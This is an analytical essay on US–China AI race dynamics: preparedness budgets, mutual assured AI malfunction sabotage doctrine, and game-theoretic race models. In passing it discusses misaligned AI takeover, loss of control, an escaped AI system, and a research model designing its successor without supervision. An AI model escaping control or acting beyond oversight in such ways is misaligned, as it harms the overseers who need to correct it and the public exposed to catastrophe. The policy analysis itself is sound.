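A legislature that pays for protection against AI catastrophe also creates jobs and contracts that depend on the danger. An agency set up to provide that protection has to justify its budget every year. The firms that sell it monitoring software hire former officials, who brief politicians on the threat. An agreement that made a rival country less frightening would cost the agency, the firms and the former officials money. President Eisenhower made the classic version of this argument in 1961, when he warned Americans about the "military-industrial complex".

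This argument applies to AI preparedness mostly by analogy. CNAS does recommend more money for CAISI, the government's testing centre, and a new working group on AI and national security that would report regularly to Congress on emerging risks. An office that must regularly report on risks has some incentive to find them, but CAISI has so far shown little sign of entrenched power.

AI companies have far more money at stake. In September 2026, Bessent accused them of warning about extinction while asking the government to shield them from liability, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people". According to Pringle's report, the 10% risk Bessent mentioned seems to have come from a safety researcher at Anthropic, who was giving an upper limit for the next decade rather than promoting the company. Still, Bessent was right to ask who benefits from a warning,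 and the same question applies to companies that warn about China when they want to avoid regulation.

If preparedness budgets were speeding up a race, official threat estimates would rise with spending even when independent tests found no new danger, and agencies would resist agreements that made their work less necessary. Legislators could guard against this by having outsiders review the estimates. They could also give some officials jobs that depend on cooperation, such as running an incident channel with Beijing, so that those officials have a reason to keep it working.

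### Preparedness as a way to win

Supporters of preparedness in Washington often present it as a competitive advantage. The CNAS report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* is subtitled "Managing AI Risks to Drive American Leadership", and it calls good risk management "not a brake on progress but a prerequisite for it". CNAS wants the government to spot new dangers early, change policy quickly and respond well to incidents, without burdensome regulation. It wrote the report for an administration whose vice president had warned that excessive caution would paralyse the technology.

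Jackson's more ambitious argument builds on the idea that countries are running five AI races at once: to develop AGI, use AI in the economy, strengthen the military with it, dominate the world market and avoid a large-scale disaster. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, he expects accidents to be a normal feature of complex, tightly connected systems. He concludes that the most successful country will be the one with the largest benefits after subtracting the harm from accidents. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint, and using it afterwards to a marathon in which each runner carries stones.

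Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country gains $100 billion a year from advanced AI but loses $60 billion of it to accidents. A second country starts three years later and gains only $80 billion a year, but loses $20 billion of it. The first nets $40 billion a year and the second $60 billion. Their total net gains are equal nine years after the first country started, and after that the second country is ahead.

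A leader who believed this would have less reason to sprint, but might treat resilience as one more contest and refuse to share good methods with a rival. Jackson's comparison of AI incidents to fires gives a reason against such secrecy, since a fire can spread from one careless user to everyone nearby. His argument also depends on accidents being damaging but survivable. There would be no marathon if the first AGI gave its owner control of the world, or escaped and destroyed it.

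It's hard to show that this way of talking speeds up a race, because it is aimed at people who already believe there is one. It also hasn't clearly made safety more acceptable. In the months after CNAS called for a stronger CAISI, the White House weakened it by removing its new director. By October 2026 Bessent was using similar language. According to Brown, he told Axios that the administration wanted "safe acceleration" and that amid the "hard scramble to the frontier", the country needed to worry more about "resilience and defense". The summer's break-ins by AI agents may have done more to bring this about than any think tank.

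A more serious weakness is that the framing gives a government a reason to accept safety measures that take little time, but no reason to accept a long delay. Officials who support testing because it helps America win may well ignore a test result that would require them to stop.

### Is a lead the best preparation?

Many American officials believe that staying ahead of China is the most important preparation. In June 2026, Bessent said that China getting ahead was the country's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September, he argued that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

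There is a good case for this view. The country with the most capable models tends to encounter new dangers first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos so they could strengthen their software. The Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to patch vulnerabilities, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If a hostile government had built such a model first, the banks might have discovered the flaws only when they were attacked.

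A lead also gives a country time to fix safety problems. If it is two years ahead, it can stop for six months to fix one and still be in front. It may have more bargaining power too, and Bessent doubted that there would be any AI talks if China were leading. If AGI does let one country dominate the others, it matters a great deal which country that is.

China's public statements partly support Bessent. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that in September its foreign ministry rejected American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". But rejecting a foreign company's appeal is different from refusing a mutual limit, and China had earlier suggested joint testing and possible regulation.

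Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing isn't in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. They start with the reasoning that makes racing attractive. In the table, higher numbers mean better outcomes for one state.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 4 | 2, or 1 after counting the dangers of a race |

With the original numbers, the two states face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 2 to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely: takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse of an obedient one, preventive war, a cascading collapse of social systems and a gradual handover of power to machines. Alignment research addresses only the first, so even a winner whose AI obeyed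 perfectly would still face the others. Reducing those dangers takes laws, treaties and institutional changes, which are slow to make.

Changing the payoff from 2 to 1 does not by itself answer Bessent, because 1 is still better than 0 if China is going to race anyway. That would change if catastrophe were worse than domination by a rival, a possibility they mention but don't pursue. Their case depends mainly on the claim that a state can influence what its rival does.

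The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but taking them literally helps explain the disagreement. Suppose China is certain to race if the United States does. Racing is then worth 1 to the United States, and holding back is worth 3 multiplied by the chance that China holds back too. Holding back is the better choice if that chance is above one-third. If racing were worth the original 2, the chance would have to be above two-thirds. People who agree about the dangers can therefore still disagree about racing because they differ on how likely China is to reciprocate. A way for the two countries to check each other's compliance would make holding back a better bet.

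They also doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. AI may improve in many small steps, none large enough to give the leader such an advantage over a close rival. Keeping a large lead is difficult because spies can steal models and competitors can train their own systems on a leading model's output. Bessent's description of Chinese models supports this. He told Axios that many were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, had no guardrails and "can be imported anywhere in the world". An American lead gives defenders some time to prepare for such models, but does not stop anyone from misusing them.

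A lead also improves safety only if the leader is willing to use it to slow down. Two weeks after saying that the country could not pause, Bessent said of the AI companies that "they can slow down any time they want to". In October, when Axios asked about executives who feared losing control of their models, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." He may have meant that one company could slow down while others preserved the American lead, or just that companies are responsible for their own products. But if they all slowed down together, that would be the pause he had ruled out. He did not indicate how large a lead the country would need before it could pause, and without some answer to that, a government can always find a reason to keep going.

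### Did preparation cause racing, or did fear cause both?

A government alarmed by AI may both prepare for disasters and speed up development, just as a homeowner afraid of burglars may buy both a lock and a gun without one purchase causing the other. Finding preparation and faster development together is therefore weak evidence that one led to the other.

Claude Mythos's hacking ability, for example, led the Treasury to help banks with their defences. In September, Bessent cited the same model to Congress as a step towards AGI and urged the United States to produce more open-source AI to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The help for banks and the call to compete both followed the arrival of a powerful model, and nothing suggests that the help caused the call.

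Preparation in the United States was also too small and came too late to have started the race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the White House published a plan with "Winning the Race" in its title. CNAS built its preparedness proposals on that plan, and more than a year after the plan appeared, Bessent was still saying that resilience needed more attention. Preparation could still add to the competition as budgets grow and governments acquire tools that work on foreign networks.

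Better evidence would come from a defensive measure that a government adopted for routine reasons, at a time when there was no new model or scare. If its rival then spent more on matching tools and cited the measure as the reason, general fear of AI would be a less convincing explanation for the spending. No clear case like this is known for AI, partly because governments rarely explain such decisions while they are still competing.

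## Does preparing to disable a rival's AI project deter a race?

Some strategists want states to be ready to sabotage a rival's AI project before it becomes dangerous or gives the rival a decisive advantage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known version of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They call the idea *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

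### How the threat should work

Suppose the United States is close to building a superintelligence. Chinese leaders would fear that the Americans might use it to dominate China or might lose control of it, and either could end the Chinese state. They would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. American leaders can foresee this, and if they expect racing to end in wrecked data centres or a war, they have a reason to slow down and negotiate. The same reasoning would restrain China if it were ahead.

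Sabotage would start small, perhaps with a covert operation to spoil a training run, and become more severe if the rival continued its project. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists what China might do, from mildest to most extreme. It could launch cyberattacks, secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinate leading researchers or fire missiles at data centres. The most extreme options are nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would wreck electronics across the United States. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

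The threat has to be public to deter anyone. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt want the United States to warn rivals that destabilising projects will provoke retaliation, and to expand its surveillance and cyber capacity. Those tools would worry a rival whatever it was building, so this kind of preparation worsens the security dilemma from the start.

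Deterrence also requires that each state can see its rival's project, recognise when it has become too dangerous, and disable it, and that the two can keep a limited attack from growing into a war. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that these conditions hold. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they name seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three.

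Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the nuclear comparison was only a teaching device. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM means acting first to stop a project. It doesn't matter much if the victim can't tell who was responsible, because the project has still stopped. They now compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That comparison isn't reassuring, because the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran couldn't do.

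### Can a state see what its rival is building?

Large data centres are hard to hide because they cost billions of dollars and give off a lot of heat, but it is much harder to tell what the computers inside are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that counting chips and data centres could miss advances in algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, even though the United States had watched Chinese AI closely for years.

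Arnold worries about false alarms as well as missed ones. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake this for a push towards superintelligence.

False alarms could outnumber correct ones even if intelligence agencies were usually right. Suppose, as a made-up example, that only 5 of every 100 suspicious build-ups are real bids for dominance, and that agencies correctly flag 90% of the real bids and wrongly flag 10% of the other build-ups. For every 100 build-ups, they would raise about 14 alarms, of which 9 or 10 would be false. A government could demand stronger evidence before attacking, but it would then miss more of the real bids.

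The threat of sabotage also makes rival projects harder to observe. A state that expects an attack as it nears superintelligence has a strong reason to hide its progress, and Arnold expects disinformation that makes projects look less advanced than they are. Spying would increase too, and a spy checking for danger can also steal the research. Each side might attack early because it expects the other to.

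Hendrycks and Khoja say these problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, since intelligence agencies would spy on AI companies anyway, and frightened governments might attack even without a doctrine that calls for it. But an announced policy of sabotage gives states another reason to hide their AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state which refuses all transparency and fortifies its projects reveals its hostile intentions. This inference seems hasty, because a state might also fortify a data centre to keep out thieves or terrorists.

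### When would a project become dangerous enough to attack?

The main red line that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely by themselves. A small lead could then grow very quickly, and people might lose control of the result. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give a rival time to act. Arnold is less confident that spies could detect a breakthrough and governments could respond in time.

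Automation can also approach that line gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem", because a developer can advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. For example, the AI company that said its models were starting to automate the development of their successors was still some way from a recursion, and it is hard to say which point in between would justify sabotage. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a forum post, argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, which pushes frightened states to act early.

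Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague red line can still deter. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how bad it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence of deterrence, since it's unclear that anyone wanted to. A company handing more of its research to machines is also not obvious in the way a national blackout is.

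They add that a state can use small attacks to show rivals what it won't tolerate. If China disrupted one training run and explained why, the United States would learn something about China's limits. This works only if American officials read the attack as a message, and they might instead see it as the start of a larger campaign.

### Would sabotage stop the project?

AI projects are currently fairly vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point to lax security at most companies and to a supply chain for advanced chips so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. But a developer can rebuild a data centre or move a training run elsewhere, and may learn to spread training across many sites. Software is even easier to protect, because a copy of a model's weights stored in another building would survive an attack. Destroying a project's computers would therefore mostly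 delay it.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a state could attack on the scale needed even to delay a rival's AI project. He says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to block the attack.

Delaney suggests a subtler method, in which China could insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or just claim that it had. The United States might then be unable to trust its model with military work, even though every data centre was intact. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM also counts stealing a model as sabotage, because theft narrows the gap between the two countries. But theft would also leave two states with a dangerous model, and do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

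A state could respond by moving its data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take time and money, which would slow the project and warn its rival. They want states to agree to leave AI projects vulnerable. The original proposal also included building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

### Would anyone back down?

In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that sabotage might not deter a determined state, because giving up a project leaves the state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. A simple calculation with invented values supports them. Suppose that holding back is worth 0 to the leading state, winning the race is worth 100, and having its project sabotaged is worth −5. If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, racing is still worth 5.5 on average, so the state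 should race.

If each successful act of sabotage also carries a one-in-ten chance of a war that the state values at −100, racing becomes worth −3.5, and the state should hold back. In this example, it is mostly the fear of war that deters the state. MAIM's supporters therefore need the risk of war to be high enough to deter one state from racing but low enough that the other will still attempt sabotage, which is a difficult balance to keep.

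The state making the threat must also worry about war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who guessed this would ignore China's threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. Rivals could reserve the harshest threats for the riskiest methods, such as recursion, and so push the racing state towards safer ones. They also present MAIM as a temporary measure that only has to hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can check each other's projects. This is a more modest claim than assured deterrence, and easier to defend.

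Delaney tries to put numbers on the whole argument:

- There is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI development by at least six months.
- If that happened, there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

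Multiplying these figures gives about 25%. They are rough personal judgments, but they help show which step a critic rejects. The second step requires real attacks, so the figures don't describe successful deterrence. But Delaney adds that the United States might not race at all if it expected China to attack and expected to give in.

#### When losing seems worse than catastrophe

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, argues that deterrence can't stop a race to AGI. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. In this region, each state keeps racing even when the chance of disaster is high, because a catastrophe would hit everyone whoever built AGI, but only the winner would benefit from success. Hendrycks and colleagues also recognise this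 attitude and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

This argument shows why warnings about dangerous AI might not stop a race. It is weaker against MAIM, because sabotage makes the race harder to win as well as more dangerous. But a state that would risk human extinction to avoid losing would presumably also risk a war, both to protect its own project and to destroy its rival's. Both sides' threats would then be believable, and neither would back down. If the Lowy Institute is right about how leaders think, MAIM is more likely to lead to war than to be ignored as a bluff.

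### Is the period before AGI the most dangerous?

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about when the danger is greatest. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned their essays.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do. She argues that a faster race could be safer if states could follow each other's progress through published tests, energy use and the amount of computing power. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react in a crisis. If Kreps is right, states following MAIM would deliberately prolong the most dangerous period. She acknowledges, though, that a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that doesn't.

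Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger, because it adds to the pressure to cut corners on safety and leaves governments less time to understand what is happening. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike, even with incomplete information. Brundage wants common safety and security standards, with ways to check that states follow them. He suggests that the United States and China may each want the other's AI projects to be secure, because neither wants terrorists to steal a powerful model. Under MAIM, states would leave their projects open to attack, and it would be hard to leave them open only to the rival government.

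James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, questions whether losing the race would be so disastrous. He argues that even AGI would not let a state safely disarm or conquer a well-prepared nuclear power, which could hide its weapons, use decoys and keep its control systems off the internet. The attacker also could not test a perfect first strike in advance. If Fearon is right, leaders have much less reason to race or to attack a rival who is ahead.

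But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack to prevent an AI superweapon that could never have worked. He therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. He also notes that China may not want to attack American projects, since it could let the Americans go first, steal their results and put them to better use.

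### Resilience instead of threats

Instead of MAIM, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each country would also stay close to the frontier, watch the other's progress and make its own AI infrastructure harder to destroy. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly over many small steps, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, rather than on winning the race or limiting its pace.

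Building a backup data centre threatens a rival less than planning to bomb the rival's data centres. Still, Mazarr's measures partly conflict. He wants countries to know as much as possible about each other's AI progress, but also to hide and disperse parts of their AI infrastructure. If rival countries hide it successfully, they won't know much about each other's progress.

Supporters and opponents of MAIM would also give governments opposite advice. Delaney says that those who prefer MAIM should avoid the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see AI projects and disrupt them without missiles. Those who would rather let the United States race should harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Both groups could support research into ways to check what a data centre is being used for.

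### Sharing information with a possible attacker

Foreign engineers who wanted to help stop a runaway AI system in an American data centre would ask how the building gets its power, which networks it uses and how the backups work, and a saboteur would ask for the same information. Mueller warns that openness about AI development can reduce a rival's suspicion while improving its ability to attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, add that inspections could expose military weaknesses and industrial secrets, because civilian and military AI are so closely connected. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to mark military AI, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. That might help with weapons, but a project that rivals want to sabotage could easily be civilian.

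MAIM also makes it risky to warn a rival about an incident. Suppose a research model in California has been designing its successor for two days without supervision. Under the agreement of September 2026, this sounds like something Washington should tell Beijing, but under MAIM it also sounds like a reason for Beijing to attack. American officials who expected sabotage would probably keep quiet until the company had fixed the problem, so the channel could fail in the emergencies where it mattered most.

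Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to encourage openness. A government that fears an attack on a harmless data centre has a reason to let inspectors confirm that the centre is harmless, and wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an off-switch that rivals would control jointly. This could work once inspections exist, but before then a government has to give information about its most valuable facilities to a rival that is still planning how to destroy them.

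A modest channel for reporting incidents could survive alongside such plans, because a warning doesn't have to include much that would help an attacker. The US government could describe what an escaped system was doing and which foreign networks it had entered without revealing American operators' shutdown procedures. The two governments could also promise not to treat a warning as grounds for sabotage. Neither could rely on that promise if the other thought its survival was at stake, but it might make officials more willing to report smaller incidents early.

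## What do formal models of a race predict?

Threats and preparations slow a race only if they change what a rival chooses to do. Game theorists study such choices with simplified models. They give each player a few options, put numbers on the outcomes and look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Because the numbers are mostly invented, governments can use these models to see which assumptions lead to racing or restraint, but not to estimate how likely a disaster is.

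### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

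A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Cutting safety makes a team more likely to win but makes its victory more dangerous, and in equilibrium the two effects balance. If nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much capability matters for winning compared with cutting safety. Teams therefore choose less safety when enmity is higher or there are more rivals, and more safety when capability matters more.

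Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can raise the danger. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give for two teams.

| What each team knows | Bitter rivals, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | Milder rivals, skill matters little (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
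| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low. But a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too, which is uncommon when μ is large. Once both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races, which are common even between strong teams. The leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, because at that level the other team gains nothing by taking more risks to overtake the leader. For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.2. Less hostile teams cut fewer corners, which is why knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own in the right-hand column.

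Complete ignorance is safest in both cases, but teams are unlikely to stay ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. That is much less true now that companies can compare their models on public tests.

### When does sharing information help?

In that model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, and a number called *decisiveness* sets how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1, a tenth of what a state could gain by dropping every precaution, gives the leader a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and almost 100% if it is 100.

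High decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly increases the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead when they learn that they are close. In the paper's main numerical example, which has an enmity of 0.9, private knowledge becomes safer above a decisiveness of about 6.

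Decisiveness is expected to rise as researchers become surer how to finish a technology. If so, sharing information would help early in a race but could do harm near the end. That would be a problem for AI, because governments may not get serious about sharing information until the race seems nearly over.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues give are less convincing than their mathematics. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States, believing it was far behind, built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this as a case where honest disclosure might have prevented a build-up. They cite the space race, which began that same month with the launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, as a case where public knowledge made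 close rivals speed up. The two cases are hard to separate, since the rocket that launched Sputnik was designed as an intercontinental missile.

An extension of the model fits AI better because it lets the losing state affect safety too, as it would if it kept testing and using its own system. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so both take less care and the race becomes more dangerous.

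### When safer technology makes a race riskier

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper, models two states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting is safer but gives the rival a chance to win.

Making the most powerful version safer reduces the chance that each use causes a disaster, but states that had been avoiding it may start using it. This response, called risk compensation, can outweigh the safety gain. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, states deploy the most powerful version at every stage if each use has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, a state that is behind can wait. Above 20%, both states can avoid the most powerful version. A safety advance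 that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore remove the most cautious equilibrium and leave only the most reckless one.

Once the technology is safe enough that both states use it, further safety improvements only reduce the danger. Bitter rivals reach that point at a lower level of safety because they accept more risk. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between mild rivals, although reducing enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model.

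Stafford and colleagues also find that close races are sometimes safer. A state that is a little behind a bitter rival may gamble on a technology it barely understands, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If it catches up, it can compete using safer technology.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask whether two states face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that being first is worth 100 more than being second, and that going faster than a rival raises a state's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Speed is then worth 30. If each state's expected loss from the shared risk of accelerated development is less than 30, each accelerates whatever the other does. If the loss is more than 30, they face a *coordination game*, in which each wants to hold back if the other does but to accelerate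 if the other accelerates.

This RAND model assumes that one state accelerating creates all the risk, so a second state adds none by accelerating too. Under that assumption, the best response to a fast rival is always to go fast. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results would change if two fast states were more dangerous than one, which seems likely.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. In their model, each state either pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe can be many times the value of winning. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty, their formulas imply that both race if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning, and that both pause, whatever the other does, if it is more than about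 8.9 times. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, which is close to how *The Manhattan Trap* describes the real situation. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a pause more likely. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and the White House has since weakened the American testing centre. If they are right about this trend, though, preparedness could make a pause less likely, because a catastrophe would look survivable.

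Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find two ways preparedness might matter. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while a safety line advances at a fixed, slower speed. There is no risk while the most capable AI model stays behind the line. Once it crosses the line, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits. The firms race when the danger beyond the line is low and keep pace with the line when it is high. At levels in between, either pattern can last.

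Moving the line faster makes restraint easier, because a firm that stays behind it gives up less speed. If the danger beyond the line is constant, raising the line's speed from half the top speed of AI development to nine-tenths of it cuts the level of danger needed for restraint by four-fifths. Fudenberg and Koh give institutional preparedness as one example of what could move the line. In their model, preparedness favours restraint if it lets developers advance safely, but if it only reduces the danger beyond the line, it makes racing more attractive.

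Secrecy is harmful here because if firms see each other's progress only when a model comes out, one can race unnoticed and build a lasting lead before the other reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, follow progress inside companies. An earlier paper of theirs, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), finds that when firms monitor each other too slowly, both may race forever, which makes ruin certain. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and that prospect can keep both slow.

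### An example with two states

An invented example shows how preparedness can change what states choose. Two states each decide whether to hold back or go fast. The prize is worth 100. They split it evenly if they make the same choice, but if only one goes fast, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of disaster is 5% if both hold back, 25% if one goes fast and 40% if both do.

If a disaster happens, each state loses *D*. A state's expected result is its share of the prize minus the chance of disaster times *D*. If both hold back and *D* is 300, each expects 50 − 0.05 × 300 = 35.

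| Choices | Disaster costs 300 | Disaster costs 120 | Disaster costs 120 if both hold back, otherwise 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 35 each | 44 each | 44 each |
| One goes fast | 5 for the faster, −55 for the slower | 50 for the faster, −10 for the slower | 5 for the faster, −55 for the slower |
| Both go fast | −70 each | 2 each | −70 each |

When the loss from a disaster is 300 and the rival holds back, a state's expected payoff is 35 if it holds back and 5 if it goes fast. If the rival goes fast, the expected payoffs are −55 for holding back and −70 for going fast. Holding back is better either way, so both states do it.

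Now suppose that backup systems and emergency plans reduce the damage from a disaster to 120. If one state holds back, the other gets 50 by going fast and 44 by holding back. If one state goes fast, the other gets 2 by going fast and −10 by holding back. Both therefore go fast, and each has an expected payoff of 2. A disaster does 60% less damage but is eight times as likely, and both states are worse off than when they were unprepared.

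Going fast always gains a state 30 units of the prize. Against a rival that holds back, it raises the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if 0.20 × *D* is less than 30, or *D* is below 150. Against a fast rival, it raises the chance by 15 points, so it is worthwhile only if *D* is below 200.

- Above 200, holding back is best whatever the rival does.
- Between 150 and 200, each state does best by matching its rival, so either outcome can sustain itself.
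- Below 150, going fast is best whatever the rival does.

Trust matters only when *D* is in the middle range. If *D* is 160, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same. If *D* is 180, any likelihood above one-third is enough.

Preparedness can help in this example. Reducing *D* from 300 to 210 raises each state's expected result from 35 to 39.5, and both states still hold back. But once preparedness leads them to race, they do better than the original 35 only if *D* falls below 37.5.

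The result is worse for a state when only its rival prepares. Suppose *D* is 120 for the prepared state and still 300 for the other. The prepared state goes fast and has an expected payoff of 50, while the unprepared state does best by holding back, with an expected payoff of −55. Here, grain stores and backup power harm the rival even though they aren't weapons, because they make their owner more willing to take risks that both states share.

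### Protection only for states that hold back

If the protection is available only when both states hold back, restraint is again best whatever the rival does, and each state expects a payoff of 44. Unconditional protection also covers a state against the danger it creates by going fast, whereas a state that goes fast loses conditional protection.

These states would have held back without any protection, so conditional aid only avoids undermining their restraint. It is less effective at starting restraint where there is none. States that hold back have just a 5% chance of needing the protection, so it is a small reward. Even protection that reduced their losses to zero would lower the 150 cut-off only to 120. The 200 cut-off wouldn't move, because a state with a fast rival gets no protection whatever it does.

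A state probably could not withhold help during a global disaster. If a pathogen or a runaway AI agent is spreading, helping the country that caused it may be the state's best way to protect itself. Withholding help would also punish civilians and neighbouring countries that had no say in the race. Leaders who foresee this will expect help anyway and develop AI quickly.

The threat to withhold help doesn't have to be certain, however. In the example, mutual restraint can last if the states think there is more than about a 13% chance that help won't come after one of them goes fast. Above about 44%, each state does best by holding back, whatever its rival does.

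A threat to refuse help is easiest to believe when the help takes months to prepare, because a government that has never trained with a rival's emergency teams cannot provide that training on the day of the disaster. Anthropic's refusal to give a Chinese think tank access to Claude Mythos shows that withholding defensive tools in advance is realistic, though the company did not offer access in return for restraint. A warning about a spreading software flaw is much harder to withhold, since the flaw may threaten the sender's own networks.

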